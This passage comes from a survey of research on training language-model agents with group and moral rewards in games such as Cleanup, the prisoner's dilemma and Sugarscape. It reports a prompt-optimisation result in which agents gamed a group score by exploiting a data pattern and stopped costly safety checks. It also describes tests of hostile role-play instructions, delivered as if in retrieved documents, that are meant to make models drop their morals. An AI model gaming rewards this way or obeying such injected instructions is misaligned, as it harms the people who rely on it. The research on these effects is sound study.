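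With this menu and a separate LoRA adapter for each agent, Qwen3 teams in Cleanup collected about 93 apples per episode. In the run the researchers examined closely, three agents ate, three cleaned and got no apples, and one hardly moved. Strongly altruistic small agents had divided the work in a similar way. When all seven Qwen3 agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples, because a single set of weights could not support both roles.

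In Harvest, most of the improvement from training did not show up in the total reward, which rose from about 77 apples to 98. Untrained agents with the same menu had ruined all six patches by about step 200 of 400, while the trained team still had two or three patches at the end. On the trained team, roughly two agents harvested while the others waited.

The reverse happened in Overcooked, a game where two cooks make soup. In a kitchen where each cook could do the whole job, the pair delivered plenty of soup, but one did nearly all the work and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They worked together only in a kitchen where neither could make soup alone. Mao and Perrault conclude that a team's reward is an unreliable measure of cooperation. The researchers always trained the whole team on the same reward, so it is unknown how long the cleaners would keep working beside selfish partners.

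Optimizing for a group score can even lead agents to stop helping. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each agent must choose an option for its own case, and one of the options is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own, and it can then post a warning. Malenfant had the model Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly rewrite its own prompt to raise the group's score. This changed no weights, but it raises the same question of what agents learn from a group reward.

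With the new prompt, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while agents gave up payoff to check a case 0.3% of the time instead of 51.1%. The prompt relied on the unsafe option always having the highest stated value, which let agents avoid it without anyone's help. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the unsafe option had the lowest stated value instead, it fell to zero.

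Malenfant then replayed each situation with and without the costly check and credited the check with the difference it made. Prompts optimised this way kept agents checking under all three patterns. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always completed the sequence of checking, warning and acting on the warning, but smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

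## Training language models on moral rewards

A group reward teaches a model to value the total payoff, regardless of who receives it, while a moral reward can target a particular act, such as betraying someone who has just cooperated. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) compared the two in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, using PPO to train the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote the motive into the reward as a formula, as Hughes and colleagues did with small agents.

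### Four rewards for the same move

In this version of the game, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets nothing. The selfish reward is the agent's own payoff, and the utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs. The norm-based reward is −3 if the agent defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A fourth reward adds this penalty to the agent's own payoff.

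The table shows the value of each reward for one move when the partner repeats its last action, either cooperation or defection.

| Reward | Defect against a steady cooperator | Cooperate with a steady cooperator | Defect against a steady defector | Cooperate with a steady defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Norm-based | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish plus norm | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

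With a cooperative partner, every reward except the selfish one favours cooperating. When the partner defects, the utilitarian reward still favours cooperating, so it leaves the agent as easy to exploit as the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the pair's combined payoff. The norm-based reward is then the same whether the agent cooperates or defects.

The combined reward favours defecting against a defector. An agent that maximised it round by round would play much like tit-for-tat, without the more complicated calculations of Advantage Alignment. Defecting always gains the agent 1 point, so any penalty above 1 makes betrayal a bad move within that round.

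Training mostly had the effects we would expect from these numbers. The selfish agent learned to defect, the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate, and the norm-based agent learned not to defect against a partner that had just cooperated. Tennant and colleagues also trained an agent on its own payoff first and then switched to a moral reward, which removed some, but not all, of its selfish behaviour. Developers would also want to know whether a moral agent stays moral if someone later trains it on its own payoff, but nobody seems to have published that test.

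### Taking the norm to other games

Tennant and colleagues then had the trained agents play four other two-player games: the stag hunt, chicken, a game in which the players want to meet but prefer different places, and one in which both do best if both defect. The norm-based agent still avoided defecting against cooperators. The utilitarian agent cooperated almost always, even where this lowered the total payoff it was trained to raise.

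The training game may explain the difference. Its payoffs never changed, and cooperating always gave the larger total, so the agent could get the full reward by always cooperating, without reading the payoffs. That strategy fails in a game where defecting gives the larger total. The norm-based agent had an easier task, because its norm depends only on what the partner did last. Its success in new games therefore shows that it kept following the norm, but not that it could tell when the norm was harmful.

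Another test suggests that the agents had partly learned to prefer a particular action label, whatever it meant. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels, the agents' behaviour changed. An agent that cared only about outcomes, or about how it treats its partner, would have switched labels and otherwise played as before.

The choices of models without moral training also depend on how the options are labelled. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models tested chose an unsteady mixture of the two. Moral training on a single game with fixed labels could easily strengthen this dependence.

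The effects of moral rewards may carry over more broadly when a model trains on public goods games. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper on the website of the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language in the prompts. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings, but only when it had trained on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited its ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs of players, which is closer to what Tennant and colleagues did, had no such effect.

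This may be because a contribution to a public good affects several people at once, while an agent in a pair can do well by reacting to one partner's last move. The 35% is a best case, so the typical effect was smaller, but the result still suggests that the choice of cooperative game matters. It also mattered in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, where lessons from a series of games that began with the prisoner's dilemma made agents too pessimistic.

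### Learning from a Kantian formula

A designer can also use a formula to write examples for the model to imitate. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o. Their moral agent combines self-interest with universalisation, the idea behind the hint in GovSim, which goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant:

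U = (1 − κ) · (own payoff against the expected partner) + κ · (own payoff if the partner acts the same way).

The weight κ sets how much the second question matters. The researchers used κ = 0.5, and they also trained a purely selfish agent with κ = 0.

The researchers used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The model has an equal chance of being either player and must say what it would do in each case. For each type of agent, they wrote 400 examples with different payoffs. Each example includes a step-by-step calculation of the best choice, assuming that partners cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. They selected most of the examples so that altruism or inequity aversion would have led to a different answer.

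Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first and 98% when replying to a cooperator, compared with 30% and 31% for people. Its choices barely changed with the payoffs, and it predicted that only about half of first movers would cooperate. Prompts describing it as self-interested or morally motivated changed its average choices somewhat, but under both descriptions it still cooperated a lot and did not adjust properly to the payoffs. Lu and colleagues tried only short descriptions, so a prompt that explained the calculation might have worked better.

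The trained moral agent responded to the payoffs in a way that a habit of being nice would not explain. In all six versions of the test game, a lone defector and its victim got 100 points between them, so if everyone defected against cooperators, a player would average 50 points over the two roles. Mutual cooperation gave each player 55 to 75 points in five versions, and in those the trained agent always repaid cooperation with cooperation. In the sixth, mutual cooperation gave each player only 45 points, and the agent repaid cooperation with cooperation 32% of the time, compared with 90% before training.

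So this agent mostly stopped cooperating where cooperation was wasteful, while Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent did not. The two experiments differed in many ways, including model size, but one likely cause is that Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs in every example, so the model couldn't learn to choose well without reading them.

The agent's behaviour doesn't match the formula perfectly. When mutual cooperation was worth 55 points, universal cooperation was only 5 points better than the alternative, while betraying a cooperator gained the agent 35. The agent said it expected about 90% of first movers to cooperate. Given that belief, betrayal is the better choice under the formula, yet the agent never betrayed anyone.

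A leftover motive could account for this. Lu and colleagues estimated envy, guilt and Kantian weights from the choices of people and models:

| Weight | People | GPT-4o before training | After moral training | Used to write the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Kantian concern | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

The training raised the Kantian weight almost to its target but reduced the guilt weight by only about a quarter. The researchers regard these weights as summaries of behaviour and don't claim to have found the model's real motives. Even so, the results suggest that the training added a new motive without replacing an old one.

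### Where the formula stops working

The Kantian agent behaved less consistently outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the ultimatum game, the responder got 10 points for rejecting an offer and at least 15 for accepting one. The reward formula has no term for envy, so the agent should have accepted every offer. It accepted the worst offer 2% of the time, compared with 54% before training. The selfish agent, which had even less reason to turn down 15 points, never accepted it. Both agents had learned from examples in which the second player often answers an unfriendly move with defection, and they may have responded to unfair offers the same way.

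Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices as competing firms. With prompts that encouraged competition, the moral agent priced well below the competitive level. With prompts that encouraged collusion, it raised its prices less than GPT-4o or the selfish agent did. The researchers see this as a benefit of moral training. But the formula favors high prices, because it is based on what a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, and both firms profit when neither undercuts the other. The formula leaves out customers, who benefit from lower prices. The agent may have been acting on a general idea of how a moral business behaves.

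In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both trained agents approved of cars that save the most people. Only the selfish agent became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, which is consistent with the two formulas. The training also made GPT-4o better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules and less prone to social bias, with little change in factual accuracy. Worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas have no obvious connection with either improvement, so practice in careful reasoning could be as good an explanation as moral preferences.

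### Rewarding moral reasoning

Most moral decisions lack the payoffs that games provide for calculating a reward. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, instead trained models on written dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to determine which of two actions a person would choose under each of three theories: utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3 4B on each set of answers.

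A choice that matched the target theory earned 3 points, and a mismatch lost 1. The model earned another 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning associated with the theory, up to 2 points. This bonus makes learning easier because it rewards partly correct attempts. A wrong choice still always scores lower than a right one, because it earns at most 1 point even with the full bonus, while a right choice earns at least 3.

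An and Du trained language models on 119 dilemmas where utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics disagree, and tested them on 50 others. They scored each model's preference for the three theories, with the scores adding up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and duty-based training raised the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue training did not raise the virtue score, perhaps because the model already favored virtue ethics before training, with a score of 0.586.

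These figures make the change look more certain than it is. The scale exaggerates differences, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean the model gave the utilitarian answer 96% of the time. The researchers also reported the best score reached on the test dilemmas during training, and the duty-based score later declined.

The models may also have learned to choose options by their position rather than their ethics. In the dataset, the duty-based answer is the first option 75% of the time and the utilitarian answer 59%. The theories agree on about three-quarters of all dilemmas, so nearly all of this difference must come from the quarter where they disagree, which the researchers used for training and testing. In that quarter, the first option was probably the duty-based choice far more often than the utilitarian one. A model could therefore raise its score by favoring one position. Reversing the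 order of the options would show whether it had learned to do so.

An and Du criticise the experiment by Tennant and colleagues for testing agents on games too similar to the training game. Their own test has a related weakness, because the new dilemmas have the same format as the old ones. The model also has no points at stake in them, so choosing what someone should do in a war zone doesn't test whether it would give up its own points for a partner.

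### Cooperators that persuade others

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained-in motive in a much less similar setting. The researchers first used a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, where five agents discuss each move and then vote. They trained Qwen3 14B to imitate arguments for cooperating written by Kimi-K2, a larger model. When one trained agent joined four ordinary copies of Qwen, the team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds instead of 24.8%. When the trained agent could only announce its vote, the team cooperated in 38% of rounds, so most of the effect came from its arguments.

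The researchers then moved the trained model to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one of them faster and has to trade for more, but can break a deal after agreeing to it. The researchers ran one population of only trained agents and another of only untrained ones, and used the same prompt to instruct both to be exploitative. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the untrained ones 21.6%. About 85% of the trained agents lived to die of old age, compared with 13% of the untrained ones.

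This is good evidence that training can outweigh a prompt in a new environment. It is weaker evidence of concern for others, because completing trades should also help a selfish agent survive in Sugarscape. Hsing and colleagues point out that the trained agents came to describe themselves as more cooperative. But their behaviour changed much more than their self-descriptions, which started at −0.8 on a scale from −1 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic) and moved by only 0.046.

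This comparison included no selfish agents alongside the trained ones, so it doesn't measure how easily the trained agents can be exploited. The training data give reason for concern, because the researchers kept only examples in which the agent cooperated regardless of what its opponent had done, and removed any that argued for retaliation. In the team game, where the stakes rise in certain rounds, a team that always cooperates with a team of defectors would lose 150 points over a full game, twice what it would lose by also defecting.

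### Hostile instructions

In Sugarscape, the prompt only gave the agents selfish values. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested moral training against role-play instructions designed to make a model abandon its morals. A real agent could encounter such instructions in a document it retrieves or a message from another agent.

Singh trained three models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that played tit-for-tat. Some were rewarded with their own payoff plus a moral reward for their actions, as in the work of Tennant and colleagues. Others were rewarded with their own payoff plus a score from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the quality of their moral reasoning. All of them then chose between actions in short stories about topics such as corruption and the distribution of medicine. Each action had a rating from 0 to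 1 for harm, deception, selfishness and similar faults, so lower scores are better.

The largest test used Gemma 2 27B, 205 stories and five training runs per method. A quarter of the training games included hostile instructions.

| Training | Score without hostile instructions | Average increase with them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral reward for actions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
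| Moral reward for reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Models trained on the random reward encountered the same hostile instructions during training and gained almost nothing from it, so practice with such instructions can't explain the improvement by itself. In an earlier test without this practice, moral training also protected the 27B model, while training it on its own payoff hardly did.

One kind of role-play still worked after training. It raised the score of the model trained on moral reasoning to 0.167, compared with 0.280 for the untrained model. Training barely weakened its effect on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, although it did help that model against the other instructions. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were too uncertain to show a benefit. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt worked much less well than training. It slightly reduced the effect of the role-play on the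 27B model and often made the smaller models do worse.

It isn't clear why the reward for actions worked. The 27B model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so there was little bad behaviour to correct, and the moral part of the reward applied in only 10 of 3,040 responses. Singh suggests that rare but consistent signals can steer training. The comparison with a random reward can't show whether the moral content mattered, because the random reward arrived in every round, and a rare reward with no moral content might have had a similar effect. The reasoning reward also arrived in every round, so it gives better evidence that the content matters. However, the model may have learned to produce what Claude scores highly, since nobody checked Claude's scores against human moral judgements.

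Either kind of moral training also lowered the 27B model's accuracy on a standard test of moral judgement, from 78% to 66.5%. The drop came from changed answers rather than garbled output. A model can therefore choose better actions under pressure but become worse at recognising what people consider wrong. Singh also found that much of the protection came from a simple change inside the model, since steering the untrained model with a single vector taken from the trained one gave 83% of the average benefit.

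### The missing rewards

None of these experiments used the motives studied most in small agents. No published study seems to have trained a language model with a reward for inequity aversion. Social value orientation is almost as neglected. Saponara and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had applied it to language models in strategic interactions. The prompts in Port of Mars are an exception, but the claim seems correct for training, apart from the summed reward.

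Researchers have used ideas related to empathy in training, but for other purposes. *RLVER* (2025) describes a model that talks with a simulated user and receives the user's emotion score as its reward. The model became much better at supportive conversation. This reward depends on another party's state, as in the experiments by Yoshida and Man, but the model gives up nothing by comforting someone.

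*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) takes an approach closer to imagining oneself in another's place. The researchers gave models pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, and trained them to process the two more similarly. They tested whether this reduced deception but did not test whether it made a model share anything.

Training a language model to be inequity-averse would require little change to existing methods. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to GPT-4o that already includes terms for guilt and envy, but they set both to zero when they wrote their training examples. With nonzero values, the same procedure would produce examples of guilty or envious play. Researchers could then test whether guilt still works in Cleanup and envy in Harvest when the players are language models.
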